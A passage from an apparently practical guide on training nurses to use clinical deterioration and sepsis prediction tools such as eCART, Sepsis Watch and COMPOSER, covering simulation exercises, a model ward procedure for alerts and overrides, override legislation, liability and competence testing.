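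Once the new readings are in the chart, the facilitator shows an updated score of 88, which is still below the threshold of 93. The charge nurse says, "She's not even alerting. Can't it wait for the night round?" The nurse should say that it can't and explain why.

**Debriefing questions**

- What did you write before you saw the 38, and did the score change it?
- When did you notice the time of the observations?
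- What were your first two sentences to the doctor?
- Correcting the data still didn't produce an alert. What would you tell a colleague who took the 88 as reassurance?
- Would you have done anything differently if the score had been 95?

Some nurses will find the bleed without noticing the old data. They have looked after the patient well, but the debriefing should return to the 18:10 column because the next patient may show fewer signs. The second scenario should involve a true alert, so that nurses also see the tool get something right.

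### What Duke's staff still didn't know after training

At Duke, rapid response nurses monitored every emergency patient's sepsis risk on a tablet and phoned the attending physician about those at high risk. Sendak describes their in-person training, which covered the diagnosis and treatment of sepsis even though they were critical care nurses. The implementation team demonstrated the workflow on a test version of the application with made-up patients, and the nurses then worked through it themselves. The nurses also received a one-page handout, and the sessions ended by covering who was responsible for what.

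Physicians learned about the program in meetings and by email. Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, starting four months after the launch. Physicians were less prepared than the nurses, and when the nurses first phoned, some asked who they were and whether the calls had to do with a lawsuit. Others wanted to know why a patient who didn't look septic was high risk. The nurses couldn't tell them, because Sepsis Watch shows its scores without reasons.

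When a tool doesn't explain its alerts, people make up reasons for them. One physician was convinced that the model gave blood cultures a lot of weight, because a call seemed to come about an hour after every order. This may have been partly right, since the model used signs of clinical suspicion such as antibiotics and lactate tests and updated every hour, but the physician had no way to check. A course can prepare nurses for this by giving them a sentence to use on the telephone: "The tool doesn't tell me why, but in the chart I found a temperature of 38.6 and a new oxygen requirement." Some Duke nurses had already learned to start with a finding from the chart to show that they had looked.

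Two other gaps were about time. Some staff saw stable vital signs as a reason to do nothing, and one nurse said that people most often failed to understand that the tool was predictive. Nurses were also uneasy with so little information and often waited for more results before calling, although the model's predictions were already good within the first hour. Sandhu suggests addressing such delays through training or a workflow change. The changes Duke had made by then were to the screen and the workflow. The team gave nurses more room for comments, made the trend lines of sepsis risk less prominent and stopped requiring calls about patients whom the physician was already treating or had clearly cleared of sepsis.

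Duke's experience also supports teaching with cases. Sendak reports that hospital leaders cared about statistics, while frontline clinicians cared about individual patients. But the cases shown before the launch illustrated how the model could detect sepsis hours before the diagnosis. Showing only successes promotes the tool, even if nobody intends it to. Several physicians later asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the tool had caught. Those cases belong in a refresher, along with ones that the tool missed and a physician caught.

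The nurses used skills in these calls that the handout didn't cover, such as grouping patients to make fewer calls and avoiding calling during shift changes. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe this as repair work. To make the technology function, nurses managed professional hierarchies and their own and others' feelings, and this work mostly went unrecognized. A trainer can at least include the telephone call in the simulation, with a colleague playing a busy, unimpressed doctor.

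### One true alert every three months

COMPOSER sends its sepsis alerts directly to emergency nurses at two San Diego hospitals. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team surveyed nurses about their needs, held education sessions, changed the alert in response to users and kept giving feedback after the launch. Nurses acknowledged about 94% of the alerts, and their responses stayed consistent over the five months.

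The average nurse received only 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month. If about 20% of alerts are true, as earlier work found, a nurse would see one true alert every three months. If the tool also catches 80% of cases, she would have a patient it missed about once a year. These are too few to learn to tell true alerts from false ones, so a hospital with a tool like COMPOSER has to rely on simulation and refreshers. Supervised use is more helpful on an eCART ward, where a nurse with five patients would see about five flagged scores a shift, but deteriorations are still too rare for every new nurse to see one in her first month.

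COMPOSER also shows why nurses need to know what each answer to an alert does. Answering "no infection suspected" silences the alert for that patient for eight hours. "Will notify MD immediately" and "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" silence it for 12 hours. A nurse who clicks the first answer to clear the screen, intending to come back, may get no further prompt during her shift.

### AI literacy and its limits

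General AI literacy courses teach none of this. Hoelscher and Pugh's guide is a good example of what they cover instead. Its six parts, one for each letter of "NURSES", cover how AI works, where to use it, what can go wrong, how staff keep their skills up to date, the ethics of its use, and nurses' influence on what comes next. The competencies it lists are understanding AI concepts, data literacy, ethics, critical thinking, and communicating with the people who build and run these systems. It also warns that staff don't always chart vital signs in real time, which matters for every tool discussed here. But the guide is broad, and includes robots, genomics and software that claims to detect AI-written essays. It is a framework for leaders and educators, and doesn't teach nurses what an eCART score of 93 means.

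Nurses ask for more practical training. For *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 emergency nurses in Shanghai who used AI triage and monitoring systems every day. The nurses wanted to be able to judge the output critically, operate the devices, cope when something went wrong, and recognise risks to data security and ethics. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, an American nursing informatics leader similarly argues that training must go beyond clicking through a dashboard. The article adds that nurses should learn to ask about a model's limits and when to override it.

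General knowledge of AI helps when a nurse changes hospitals, because she will know to ask what the new score predicts and for whom. It fits well into orientation or a nursing degree, but it shouldn't count as preparation for a particular tool. The 20-hour course in the Pakistani trial didn't prevent physicians from following wrong advice. If a hospital has two hours to train each nurse, it should spend most of that time on the tool she will be using.

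### What studies of training have measured

Research on nurses and AI often measures opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Nursing* (Tawhari, Tumala and Tawhari, 2026) reviewed nine cross-sectional studies and one earlier review, from countries including China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Nurses' knowledge of AI varied, their attitudes were mostly positive, and they wanted structured training. A survey taken at one point in time can show that nurses want a course, but not whether a course changes what they do at the bedside.

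Studies that measured patients' outcomes have usually introduced training and software together. Manaktala and Claypool's (2017) sepsis program combined staff education with new procedures and alerts to nurses' mobile devices. Deaths fell from 51 of 566 patients with sepsis before the program to 9 of 212 afterwards. The Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario's *Recommendation 4.0 Evidence Profile (Quantitative)* rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because the study had no control group and few deaths.

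The COMPOSER study was larger, with 6,217 patients, and recorded both nurses' responses and patient outcomes. In-hospital mortality from sepsis was 9.5% after the launch, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The decrease was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Neither study can separate the effect of the education from that of the alerts, and the CONCERN trial has the same limitation despite its much stronger design.

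A hospital with several wards could learn more with little extra effort. It could switch the tool on everywhere on the same day but give half the wards, chosen at random, the full course and the others only the ward sheet for the first two months. It would then compare the time from an alert to the next full set of observations. This doesn't measure the most important skill, noticing a deterioration the tool has missed, so nurses from both groups should also go through a simulation of one.

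### Night staff, agency nurses and charge nurses

A course held on weekday afternoons will miss night nurses, who most need it because fewer doctors are on duty and they may have nobody to ask about an odd score. The trainer should run the session at the start of a night shift and use the night escalation numbers in the simulation.

An agency nurse who arrives at 19:00 for one shift can't do a 140-minute course. She can spend ten minutes reading the ward sheet, answer two questions (what does the score predict, and what do you do if you're worried and there's no alert?) and get the name of a trained nurse who will go through any alert with her. If she can't answer the questions, the charge nurse should take responsibility for her patients' alerts that night. At Duke, staff could find help on the tablet that one nurse handed to the next every 12 hours, which held links to the training page,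 a map of the department and all the clinicians' telephone numbers.

Charge nurses need the same course plus about half an hour on how to respond when a nurse disagrees with the tool. The Hart case is a good one to rehearse. One nurse plays Hart and refuses to give the fluids, and the charge nurse practises asking "What have you seen?" and calling a prescriber instead of repeating the protocol. Without this session, bedside nurses may learn to question the tool while their supervisors still believe that alerts must be followed.

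### Who should teach

Colleagues are the most convincing trainers. At Duke, physicians and nurses who had helped to design Sepsis Watch promoted it to their peers in the last weeks before the launch, while the statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff. The first nurse to use the tool had also helped to design it. People who help to build a tool tend to like it, so a ward should have at least one peer trainer who was doubtful at the start. All peer trainers need time off the rota to teach.

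Vendors know their software best and can teach nurses how to use it, but they also profit when staff use the product and the hospital renews the contract. A trainer should ask for the vendor's slides in advance and check that they include the tool's positive predictive value, an example of a missed case and the patients for whom the tool is unsuitable. If these are missing, the vendor can demonstrate the software and the hospital's own staff can teach the rest. Tools built in-house carry a similar conflict of interest. For example, several of the people who built, introduced and evaluated Sepsis Watch are named inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to a company, though they hold no shares in the company.

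### When the tool changes

Small changes to a screen can mislead nurses who know the old version well. The first version of Sepsis Watch marked sepsis treatments only once they were complete. The second, released two months after the launch, also marked treatments that someone had ordered. A nurse who still read every mark as "done" could have believed that a patient had received an antibiotic when it had only been ordered. Frontline nurses reviewed the new version before it went live, which is a good time to find changes that nurses could misread and explain them in the announcement.

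When a hospital changes a tool's alert threshold, nurses need a short briefing and a new ward sheet. Raising eCART's threshold from 93 to 97, for example, means fewer alerts but more missed deteriorations. The trainer should show nurses both columns of the 10,000-score table before the change, because afterwards they will notice only the drop in alerts.

A retrained model is harder to spot because the screen may look the same. The San Diego team checks COMPOSER's sensitivity and PPV every two weeks and has set the levels at which it would retrain the model. The trainer has to be told about any retraining. The retrained model may give the old practice cases different scores from the ones printed on them, so someone should run each case through it before the next class.

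## Writing the standard operating procedure for alerts and overrides

A nurse who has taken the course may recognise a bad alert but not know whether she is allowed to close it. Adam Hart had a sound reason for refusing to give the fluids, but a passing physician had to settle the argument. The SOP should name the person who settles such arguments and everyone else involved between the alert and the treatment. The times and roles suggested below are judgements, and each ward should test them before approving them.

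### Patients, recipients and response times

The first clause defines which patients the alerts are for and who confirms that a patient is one of them. A hospital can have the software filter patients by age and ward, or have a nurse confirm each one. Filtering takes no staff time, but it relies on the bed list, which may be wrong about a patient waiting in the emergency department. A nurse can catch that error if they remember to check. For eCART, a filter plus a nurse's check on admission and transfer should be enough. With AHI, the nurse has more to do, because someone has to notice a new arrhythmia or DNAR order. For patients receiving comfort care, the doctor who writes the order should also record whether alerts stay on.

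The next clause names the person who receives the alert.

| Recipient | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Nearest to the patient and knows what has changed | May be busy with someone else |
| Charge nurse | Sees the whole ward and can send another nurse | Has to find out about the patient first |
| Rapid response nurse | Handles more alerts, so sees more true ones | Works at a distance and has to persuade people by telephone |
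| Ward doctor | Can write orders | Often covers several wards and can't attend every alert |

On most wards, it is best to send the alert to the bedside nurse first, then to the charge nurse if nobody acknowledges it within ten minutes. If everyone gets the alert at once, each person may assume that someone else has gone to the patient.

In AgileMD's data, about one in seven scores of 97 or more preceded deterioration, compared with about one in 20 scores from 93 to 96 (20 of 413 in the 10,000-score table). This difference supports two time limits for reaching the patient, say 15 minutes for the higher scores and 30 for the lower, although a single limit is easier to remember. The time should be counted from when the software sends the alert, so that an alert nobody opens still counts as late.

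The limits also have to fit the staffing. The hypothetical 24-bed ward had about 23 flagged scores in a 12-hour shift, and a five-minute check for each would take nearly two hours of nursing time. The ward can reduce this by requiring the full check for a patient's first alert, and for later ones only if the score has moved into the higher band, the patient's condition has changed or some hours have passed. If nurses can't meet a limit, they will soon ignore it, and perhaps the rest of the SOP too.

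### Automatic actions and orders

The software can safely send the alert, add the patient to a list and prompt for new observations. Nurses can examine the patient, repeat measurements and call for help on their own authority, but treatment needs an order from someone licensed to prescribe.

Deciding who may start blood tests is harder. A hospital may let nurses start them under a standing order, which a prescriber signs in advance for any patient who meets set criteria. This saves time when the doctor is slow to answer. But if the alert is the only criterion, about ten in every eleven eCART alerts at the threshold of 93 would lead to a blood test for a patient who does not then deteriorate. A better standing order requires both the alert and a bedside finding, such as new confusion or a systolic pressure below 90.

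A protocol can turn advice into an order in practice through standing orders. Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis tool with an "adjunctive" label, and a committee attaches a set of treatments to the alert so that nobody forgets them. The health record then opens the treatment orders with the boxes already ticked, and managers begin to count how many alerts led to antibiotics within an hour. A nurse now has to explain herself only if she doesn't follow the alert. The label hasn't changed, but staff on that ward treat the alert as an order, as Hart's charge nurse did.

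Having a nurse at the end of such a process is weak protection. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, reviewed 28 reports, many on systems that carry out several steps of a task. They caution that having a professional at the end of a workflow doesn't prove that the review was informed, timely or independent.

For the response to an alert, the SOP should use verbs such as "assess" and "call", and use "give" and "start" only for steps that follow a bedside finding and an order. Order sets should open with no items preselected. Managers should measure time to assessment instead of time to treatment, at least for alerts that are mostly false.

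### Who may override, alone or with a second person

Requiring a second person to approve every override guards against an inexperienced nurse's mistakes, but the extra work grows with the number of false alerts. On the hypothetical ward, about 21 of the 23 flags in a shift are false, and a charge nurse who has to approve 21 overrides will start approving them without reading them.

The override rule can depend on what the nurse wants to do. If she has seen the patient and can name the tool's error, she should be able to close the alert alone. If she can't name it, a second nurse should see the patient. She needs a prescriber to decline a treatment.

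### Recording the reason

Override reasons recorded only as free text are hard to count. One nurse might write "known", another "MD aware" and a third "on abx", and a reviewer can't tell whether they mean the same thing. Busy nurses will also leave the field blank.

If the screen stays blocked until the nurse picks a reason for an override, the records will be complete but may be wrong. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 overrides are due to faulty input, the first reason on the list, and that in a third of the other 80 the nurse clicks the first reason just to clear the screen. The records will then show about 47 faulty inputs, and the hospital may spend months looking for a charting problem that is less than half as common as recorded. Nurses also tend to face the blocked screen before they have seen the patient, when they have no reason to give.

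Answers can also be distorted if each button has a different effect. In COMPOSER, the answer determines how long the alert stays silent, so a nurse may choose an answer to get the length of silence she wants. Nurses should be able to give a reason and silence the alert as separate choices.

A short list that the nurse completes after the check, with space for a brief comment, avoids most of these problems. The clinical reasons on the list are those in the earlier table.

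| Reason | Words to add | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the patient criteria | Which criterion | Care continues without the score |
| Input wrong or out of date | Which value, and the new reading | Nurse reads the recalculated score |
| Repeat measurement contradicts an output about the present | The reading and its time | Routine observations continue |
| Already known and under treatment | Who knows, and the plan | Nurse calls if the patient is worse |
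| Action unsafe for this patient | Why, and which prescriber | Prescriber gives another order |
| Other | A few words | Charge nurse reads it the same shift |
| Not yet assessed | None | Alert returns in 15 minutes |

The last entry lets a nurse who is holding a pressure dressing on another patient answer truthfully without recording an override. A call for help made without an alert also needs its own entry so that it is counted.

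The software should record the times, the score and the version automatically. The SOP should state who can see an individual nurse's overrides and for what purpose, because nurses who don't know this may choose the answer that looks safest for them.

### When staff disagree

A nurse who wants more help than the score suggests should be able to call for it without anyone stopping her. If she wants to withhold a treatment, the prescriber decides. A charge nurse could settle the question faster, but usually can't write the replacement order, and in the Hart case the charge nurse insisted on the protocol.

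If a prescriber confirms a treatment that the nurse still believes will harm the patient, the nurse should call the doctor directly senior to the prescriber and the nursing supervisor. The SOP should allow her to decline to give the treatment, provided she stays with the patient until someone else takes over. Ten minutes is a reasonable time to wait for an answer in most cases. That is too long for a patient in shock, and the nurse should call the rapid response team straight away.

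### A silent tool, an outage or a new version

An unflagged patient gets the ward's normal observations and no fewer. If the software mutes repeat alerts, the SOP should state for how long.

The ward needs a rule for when the tool counts as down. The last scores can stay on the screen after the data feed stops, so a charge nurse who checks the time on the newest score at each handover will notice an outage sooner than one who waits for the IT department to announce it, though waiting is simpler. During an outage, nurses can use a paper score such as MEWS. When the tool returns, they should read the current scores first and leave the backlog of old alerts to whoever reviews the outage.

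Each SOP should apply to one version of the tool and one set of thresholds. If the SOP expires when the version changes, someone has to review it, but a weekend upgrade could leave the ward with no procedure. The hospital can prevent this by requiring the SOP's owner to sign the revised page before anyone switches on a new version.

### A model SOP for one ward

*Illustration only. This is an invented procedure for eCART alerts on an adult ward. Each hospital must set its own times, thresholds and roles, and have its clinicians and lawyers approve them.*

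1. **Patients.** Adults aged 18 or over on Ward 6. The nurse confirms this on admission and transfer. For a patient receiving comfort care, the doctor records whether alerts stay on.
2. **Recipient.** The alert goes to the patient's nurse. After 10 minutes without acknowledgement it goes to the charge nurse, who attends or sends another nurse.
3. **Time.** A nurse reaches the patient within 15 minutes of an alert at 97 or more, and within 30 minutes at 93 to 96.
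4. **Check.** The nurse completes the bedside sequence and charts a full set of observations. If the patient looks seriously ill, she calls the rapid response team first. A repeat alert needs a new check if the score has risen to 97 or more, the patient has changed or four hours have passed.
5. **Treatment.** Nobody starts treatment because of the score alone. Treatment needs a prescriber's order, or a standing order that requires a bedside finding.
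6. **Override.** After the check, the nurse may close the alert alone if she can name the reason. If she can't, a second nurse sees the patient. To decline a treatment, she calls a prescriber at once.
7. **Record.** The nurse selects a reason and adds a few words.
8. **Concern without an alert.** Any member of staff may call for help at any score. Nobody may cancel or delay the call because of the score.
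9. **Disagreement.** If there is no answer or agreement within 10 minutes, the nurse calls the next more senior doctor and the nursing supervisor. In shock, she calls the rapid response team at once. A nurse stays with the patient.
10. **No current score.** A missing score, or one based on overdue observations, gives no information. In an outage, nurses use the paper score every four hours. They report suspected faults to the owner.
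11. **Protection.** The hospital will not punish a nurse for an override that she made in good faith, within her scope of practice, after assessing the patient. It may still review the care.
12. **Version.** Valid only for eCARTv5 with thresholds of 93 and 97. Owner, telephone number, approval date, review date.

The hospital should think hardest about clause 11. It protects a nurse who examined the patient, overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong, but not one who closed the alert without examining the patient. Unconditional protection would be simpler and probably more reassuring, but the hospital could then do little about careless dismissals.

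### Checking the SOP against NAVIGATE-AI

NAVIGATE-AI is a memory aid for nurses who use AI advice, and its developers also list points for managers. Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, advise hospitals to

- define when AI advice needs independent verification, and who is accountable for overseeing it
- train staff continually, in ways that suit their roles
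- involve nursing leaders in buying tools
- give nurses a way to report faults, override advice and raise concerns without fear of professional consequences
- monitor overrides, near misses and signs of alert fatigue
- make sure that nurses don't answer alone for the limits of a system
- include bedside nurses in design, pilots and evaluation.

The model SOP covers the first and fourth points, and part of the fifth. A ward procedure can't cover purchasing or the division of blame, so someone above the ward has to handle them.

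The points are a sensible checklist with very little testing behind them. They come from a review of 14 publications and the researchers' own judgement. A panel of 31 professionals, 24 of them from Jordan, rated the seven parts of the memory aid for relevance, but the published ratings don't cover the management points. The average rating was 0.78, below the 0.90 the researchers had set in advance, and only three of the seven parts reached the 0.78 required of a single item. Nobody has tested whether the framework is usable on a ward or helps patients. (The seven parts spell NURSE-AI, the original name, which the team dropped after finding another publication that used it.)

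The best-rated part also shows why a hospital shouldn't copy the framework into its SOP unchanged. Its bedside instruction is to override the AI when clinical signs contradict the output. That suits AHI but not a forecast for the next 24 hours, because current normal signs don't contradict such a forecast.

### What unions, associations and hospitals want

Nurses' unions want the law to protect overrides. In May 2026 the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026) asked legislators to affirm clinicians' ability to override AI-driven decisions without retaliation. National Nurses United, its national union, also wanted to stop developers and hospitals from scapegoating the worker who used the tool. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union is more critical of AI than most US unions but doesn't reject it completely.

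Professional bodies put more weight on responsibility and on nurses' part in governance. Under the International Council of Nurses' code, as El Arab and colleagues summarise it, nurses are personally accountable for their practice, and technology should support human relationships, not replace them. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) reports an interview with the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who worries that companies develop clinical tools without nurses and that nurses don't govern them. Goettl is hopeful about sepsis models and wants the nurses who will receive an alert to help design how it reaches them.

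Hospital leaders accept that clinicians should decide, but oppose an override that nobody can review. According to the California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), clinicians already hold full authority over care decisions. The association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included physicians and health plans, objected that the bill would let a worker override a tool "without review or supervision". The coalition also feared that a hospital could become liable for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline.

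That last claim is hard to reconcile with Hart's experience. But the hospitals are right that some overrides are negligent and that they need to be able to act on them. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April version describes a ban on retaliation "based solely on" overriding the tool or relying on it. Under that wording, a hospital could presumably still discipline a nurse for failing to examine the patient. In practice, the override and the failure would often be the same event, and the nurse and the hospital would argue about which one the discipline was for.

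### Bills and laws of 2025 and 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on several of these bills at the end of September 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) gives the outcomes. As of June 2026, the last action Modern Action listed for the federal bill was its referral to a Senate committee.

| Measure | Relevance to overrides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1979 | Hospitals must take reasonable steps to preserve professionals' independent judgement | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
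| California SB 503 | Hospitals must monitor tools for biased effects; developers must supply documentation | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employers can't discipline staff on software output alone | Signed; in force from 1 July 2027 |
| California AB 2575 | Would have banned retaliation for overriding or following a tool | Vetoed 30 September 2026 |
| Federal S. 2997, Right to Override Act | Would create a right to override and ban reprisals | Introduced 9 October 2025; in committee at last report; not law |

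Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected nurses' jobs, because he considered its "solely based on" test impractical and because the labor commissioner, who would have enforced it, has no medical expertise to judge standards of care. A separate California law protects nurses' judgement. A nurse could argue that a hospital that punishes sound overrides hasn't taken "reasonable steps" under that law, but no court can have ruled on this before the law takes effect.

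The legislature weakened AB 1979 before passing it. The April version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a tool's output, according to the Medical Board of California. The California Hospital Association objected that the duty to "ensure" this was unenforceable and that the definitions covered even a predictive deterioration score. The final law requires only reasonable steps, and the association moved to a neutral position, according to its *Bill Tracker*. The law still appears to cover deterioration scores, because the definition quoted in Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) includes AI predictions that aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment.

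The law also bans AI from independently performing a function that requires a licence, so a hospital should get legal advice before letting an alert place orders automatically. AI also may not direct unlicensed staff to perform such a function, which is a reason to send alerts to a registered nurse rather than an assistant. How much these bans will change practice is unclear. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports that neither the legislator's spokesman nor the nurses' association gave an example of a current practice that the law forbids.

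The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require employers to have an override policy, provide training on when and how to override, and set up a committee that meets every quarter and has at least as many non-managers as managers. Employers couldn't punish a nurse for an override that follows the policy, including with a worse schedule or a poor performance review. Civil penalties would reach $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations.

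The bill defines an override narrowly, as a decision contrary to the software's output, including its recommendations. In the Hart case, the software flagged sepsis, but the fluids came from the hospital's protocol, so a lawyer for the hospital could argue that Hart never overrode the software. A hospital that borrows from the bill should therefore extend its protection to overriding actions that a protocol attaches to an alert, as the definition in this reference does.

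The bill would also prohibit sharing override data about an identifiable professional, except to inform a patient or in legal proceedings. Hospitals could still review how the tool performs. The restriction would reassure nurses, but it could also make it harder to find a nurse who closes every alert without reading it.

### Duties in the EU, in US accreditation and in England

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, though not all of it applies yet. Article 26 covers hospitals that use high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. These hospitals must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 mainly binds the maker, who must design the system so that the person overseeing it can disregard or override the output. An SOP that gives nurses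 no authority to override the output would defeat the purpose of both articles.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new date for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 4, on staff's AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have shifted that duty from employers to governments, so a hospital should check the amended text before citing Article 4 as the legal basis for its course.

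In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, staff training, local monitoring and the reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't have the force of AB 1979, but a hospital can use it to show good practice.

In England, Regulation 12 of the 2014 health and social care regulations legally requires providers to make sure that staff are competent to give care safely and that they use equipment safely. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, also publishes guidance on managing medical devices, which covers user training. That guidance isn't law, but a hospital that ignored it would find it harder to show that it had met Regulation 12.

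### Who answers for harm

Suppose a nurse gives a dialysis patient a large volume of fluid because of a sepsis alert, and the patient's lungs fill. In an ordinary negligence claim, the court asks whether each person took reasonable care. For the nurse, that means whether she noticed the catheter and questioned the order. The prescriber is responsible for the order, and the hospital is usually responsible for its employees' actions as well as its own protocol. The alert is a poor excuse for any of them if the label warns against treating on it alone. A hospital whose protocol required the fluids on the alert alone would probably have the weakest defence.

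The developer may also be liable if the software was defective or its warnings were inadequate. According to CalMatters, California already bars anyone who developed or used AI from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575, which was vetoed, would also have barred the defence that the clinician's failure to override was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A developer or hospital in California can therefore still try this argument against the nurse, though it would be harder for a hospital to make if its SOP discouraged overrides.

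If a nurse overrides an alert and the patient deteriorates, the bad outcome doesn't prove negligence, because even careful nurses will sometimes close a true alert when most alerts are false. She is in a much better position if the record shows that she saw the patient, what she measured and whom she called. Closing the alert without going to the bedside would be hard to defend. The federal bill on the right to override would protect her from her employer, but it states that it gives no protection from malpractice or negligence claims.

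A patient's lawyer may use the 15-minute limit in the hospital's own SOP as evidence of what reasonable care required, which is another reason not to set a limit that the night shift can't meet.

Lawyers Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, read the California laws as making hospitals and clinics responsible for bedside AI alongside developers, but nobody has yet enforced those laws. It is also unclear how a court would treat a nurse who followed or dismissed a type of alert that is wrong ten times out of eleven. El Arab and colleagues found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI error. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, report that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for a mistake. A hospital can at least confirm in writing, before the alerts go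 live, that its insurance covers nurses who follow the SOP, whether they act on an alert or override it.

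## Testing competence and reviewing overrides

The model SOP lets a nurse close an alert on her own if she can name the reason. This is safe only if nurses can tell a good reason from a poor one, and a hospital can test that before they use the tool. Once the alerts are live, the hospital also has to review how nurses responded to them and what happened to the patients.

### What to test

A competence check should cover five skills, and no single method suits them all. The last column lists errors serious enough to fail a nurse regardless of total score.

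| Skill | Method | Task | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient criteria | Quiz with short patient records | Decide whether the tool applies to each of five patients | Taking reassurance from a score for an excluded patient |
| Meaning of a flag | Quiz | State what the score predicts, by when, and roughly how many flags are true | Treating a missing output as a low score |
| Bedside check | Observation or simulation | Check the inputs and take a full set of observations | Closing an alert without seeing the patient |
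| Justified override | Written cases, then simulation | Name the fault and what to do instead | Declining a treatment without calling a prescriber |
| Escalation | Simulation with a telephone call | Get help for a patient who has no alert | Waiting because the score is low |

A quiz is cheap and quick to mark, but a nurse can pass it and still dismiss alerts without going to the bedside. Watching her respond to a real alert is more realistic, but few shifts will involve a deterioration that the tool misses, which a simulation can include. When Fifth Eye tested AHI with users, it similarly reserved comprehension questions for critical knowledge that a simulation couldn't test, according to the FDA summary at Innolitics.

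Trainers can also take quiz questions from AHI's manual, such as whether to decrease vigilance when the bar goes from red to green. The manual's answer is to maintain the normal course of care and rely on other clinical measures, which is hard to mark as a yes or a no. The question works better when it describes a patient. For example, a nurse has just measured a blood pressure of 86/50 and a pulse of 101, and the bar turns green as the pulse drops to 98. The patient no longer meets AHI's definition of "unstable", but his blood pressure is as low as before, so the nurse still calls the doctor.

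### Rules from the laboratory and the equipment store

US law already has detailed competence rules for people who run laboratory tests, including some bedside tests. *Assessing Personnel Competency*, a brochure from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), lists six required procedures. The table pairs each with a possible equivalent for a prediction tool.

| Laboratory procedure | Equivalent for a prediction tool |
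|---|---|
| Watch a routine test | Watch the nurse respond to a live alert |
| Monitor how staff record and report results | Read her charting and listen to a handover or call |
| Review worksheets and quality control records | Read several alerts she has closed, with the patients' charts |
| Watch instrument maintenance and function checks | Watch her check the electrodes, the monitor link or the time of the last observations |
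| Test samples with known results | Give her past cases with the outcome hidden |
| Assess problem-solving | Simulate an outage, a gray bar or a disagreement with a supervisor |

LabCE's *Competency Assessment in POCT*, training material on bedside testing, advises matching each procedure to an assessment tool, such as a checklist, quiz, case study or test sample. It recommends checklists for direct observation.

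The law requires all six procedures for each person and test every year, and at least twice in the first year. If a laboratory changes its analyser or method, staff must show competence before they report patients' results. A hospital could copy this by checking nurses before they handle alerts alone, again at six months and then every year, with a short recheck whenever the software or the alert threshold changes. Laboratories can spread the procedures across the year, and so could a ward. For example, the peer trainer could observe one alert in March and read some closed alerts in September.

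Attending a course doesn't count as a competence check under these rules, and neither does an annual appraisal of someone's behaviour at work. The rules don't require checks for "waived" tests, the simplest category, although CMS considers them good practice. The rules also don't cover software such as eCART, so a hospital that applies them to such software does so by choice.

The fifth procedure is the hardest to transfer because a past patient's outcome doesn't show what the nurse should have done, whereas a blood sample with a known potassium level has one correct answer. For example, a patient who deteriorated at midnight may have shown no sign of it at six in the evening. Two experienced clinicians should therefore agree on the correct response to each case, using only what the nurse could have known at the time.

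Hospitals commonly use a simpler sign-off for equipment such as infusion pumps. The nurse sets up the pump in front of a trainer, who ticks off each step and signs a form. This suits a fixed sequence, such as placing AHI's electrodes, linking the patient to the monitor and changing an exclusion. The sign-off tests judgement poorly, because a nurse can operate the display perfectly and still believe a wrong output. For most tools, the hospital needs the sign-off for operating the screen and a test closer to the laboratory procedures for everything else.

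### Two nurses with 14 out of 20

A total score can hide opposite faults. Suppose a test has 20 cases, 12 with right advice and eight with wrong advice.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Total correct | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Nurse A and Nurse B need different training, but a trainer who saw only their total scores would send both to the same refresher. Nurse A follows nearly all of the tool's advice. She scored 14, only two more than she would have scored by always agreeing with it, so she needs practice in finding its faults. Nurse B catches more of the wrong advice, but she also dismissed three correct warnings, which on a ward would be about patients who needed help. She needs to practise checking warnings before she dismisses them.

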